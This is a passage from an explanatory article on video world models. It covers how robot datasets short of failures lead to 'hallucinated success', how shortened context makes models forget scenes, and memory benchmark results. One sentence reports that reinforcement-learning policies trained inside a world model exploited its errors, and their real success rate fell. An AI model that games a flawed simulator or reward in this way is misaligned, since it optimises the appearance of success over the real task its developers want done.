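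The tasks are also simulated, without the sensor noise and hidden variables of real robots. The model trained on sequences of 24 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video, so the study provides little evidence about scenes that leave the camera's view for longer.

### Robots that rarely see failure

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so they contain few examples of what happens when a gripper misses. *Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing models on simulated grasps, about half of which were related to failures. The best model predicted the object's movement with only 10.4% less error than a still image, and two models did worse than the still image. Objects in the predicted videos tended to stay put even when the gripper actually pushed or turned them.

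Zhao and colleagues replaced half of a training set of successful holds with attempts in which the gripper closed without securing the object. Error on that kind of contact fell by 18.0%, while error on successful holds rose slightly, from 7.09 to 7.33 pixels. These changes came from the mixture of data, since the amount stayed the same.

Other results from the same study show that suitable data isn't always enough and that design matters too. Training on a broad set of successes and failures reduced the object error by about a quarter for two models, Cosmos3 Nano and LingBot-VA, but raised it by 23% for a third, DreamDojo, although DreamDojo's predictions of the gripper improved. With the same data, new training objectives that emphasise the area of contact and track points on the object's surface reduced Cosmos3 Nano's error by a further 4.4%, far less than the data had.

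Experiments with real robots provide similar evidence. In *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026), one AI model proposed tasks from camera images and another controlled the robot, which handled objects for up to eight hours without supervision. The researchers compared training on six hours of this robot play with training on six hours of human demonstrations or six hours of people freely handling the objects (human play). On videos of missed grasps, a measure of visual error was 0.080 after training on demonstrations, 0.071 after human play and 0.066 after robot play. On successful attempts, all three scored between 0.082 and 0.086.

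The most common failure of the models trained on human data was "hallucinated success", where the video shows the robot completing a task that it actually failed. This makes it more likely that the robot models Xu and colleagues found were over-optimistic because of a shortage of failures in the training data, though it doesn't rule out confounding. Policies trained by reinforcement learning inside the demonstration-based model exploited such errors, and their real success rate fell. Training inside the play-based model raised the real success rate by up to 65%.

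Variety alone was not enough. Human play gave the worst estimates of how well robot policies would perform, probably because people handled the objects in ways the policies never did. The play-based model's estimates correlated with real success rates at 0.88 across 18 policies, but Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it still makes false predictions.

A model can help compare policies even when its estimates are biased. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that its model overestimated the success of actions unlike those in its data and underestimated the success of familiar ones, but ranked the policies correctly. A shortage of failures in the data could explain the overestimates but not the underestimates.

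### Forgotten scenes

Some failures would remain even with unlimited training data. Suppose a camera films a reception desk, turns away for a minute and turns back. If the model's context holds only the last two seconds, it has to generate the desk without the earlier footage. With ten equally common kinds of desk, even a perfectly trained model would generate the right one only 10% of the time. The rest of the time, it would generate a desk that is possible given its context but ruled out by the full history.

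In *SceneMemBench*, Si, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by shortening the history that existing models received. They gave six models the true video of a camera's journey and had them generate only the return to an earlier scene. They kept the trained networks, camera commands and random seeds the same. The table gives the similarity between the generated and real scenes for 48 journeys, where 1 is a perfect match.

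| Model | Full history | Last two seconds | Last frame only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-Game 3 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Zing-World 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Matrix-Game 3.5 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| LingBot-World v2 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| SANA-WM | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Models did better with the full history than with only the last two seconds in 33 of 36 comparisons, which covered six measures of similarity for each model. Nothing else changed, so the missing history caused the difference. But SANA-WM gained almost nothing from the full history on this measure, so a model can receive the relevant frames and fail to use them.

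In a separate test, the models generated the whole journey themselves. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 had the highest average scores, but the scene sometimes changed by the time the camera returned to it. An AI judge gave its spatial layout 0.89 out of 1 when the camera turned away and back, but 0.30 when the camera moved forward and then looked back. Forgetting may not explain all of that drop, because looking back also reveals surfaces that no earlier frame showed, and these could look more than one way.

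A longer context takes more computation, so the choice of frames matters. *WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of giving the same trained model, LingBot-World v2, access to past frames. Of the two with the same limited budget, one kept only recent frames, and the other also retrieved older frames that showed the part of the scene coming into view.

| Frames available to the model | Person's identity | Object's appearance | Surroundings | Time per video |
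|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 322 s |
| Recent and relevant older frames | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 263 s |
| Recent only | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 260 s |

Retrieval recovered most of what the short context lost, without any new training data. The design of the memory, and not only gaps in the training data, could therefore explain why models forget scenes. *MemoBench* (2026), another test of objects that leave the view and reappear, led to a similar conclusion. It reports that no model scored above 0.6 for reappearing objects, and that learning to follow camera movements was not enough to teach models to remember objects.

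Memory doesn't prevent errors from building up. When the camera turned away and back three times, nine models' average score for an object's appearance fell by 0.23 between the first and third returns. Some of the decline came from the camera pointing in the wrong direction, but scores for the surroundings also fell when the camera had returned correctly. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models using their own earlier frames as input.

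A model can also score well on memory but fail to predict change. HY-WorldPlay had the best scores of the nine models for preserving people, objects and surroundings, but it started an event only 31.7% of the time when the instructions called for one. *MemoBench* similarly reports that models without camera control looked more consistent because they generated almost motionless video.
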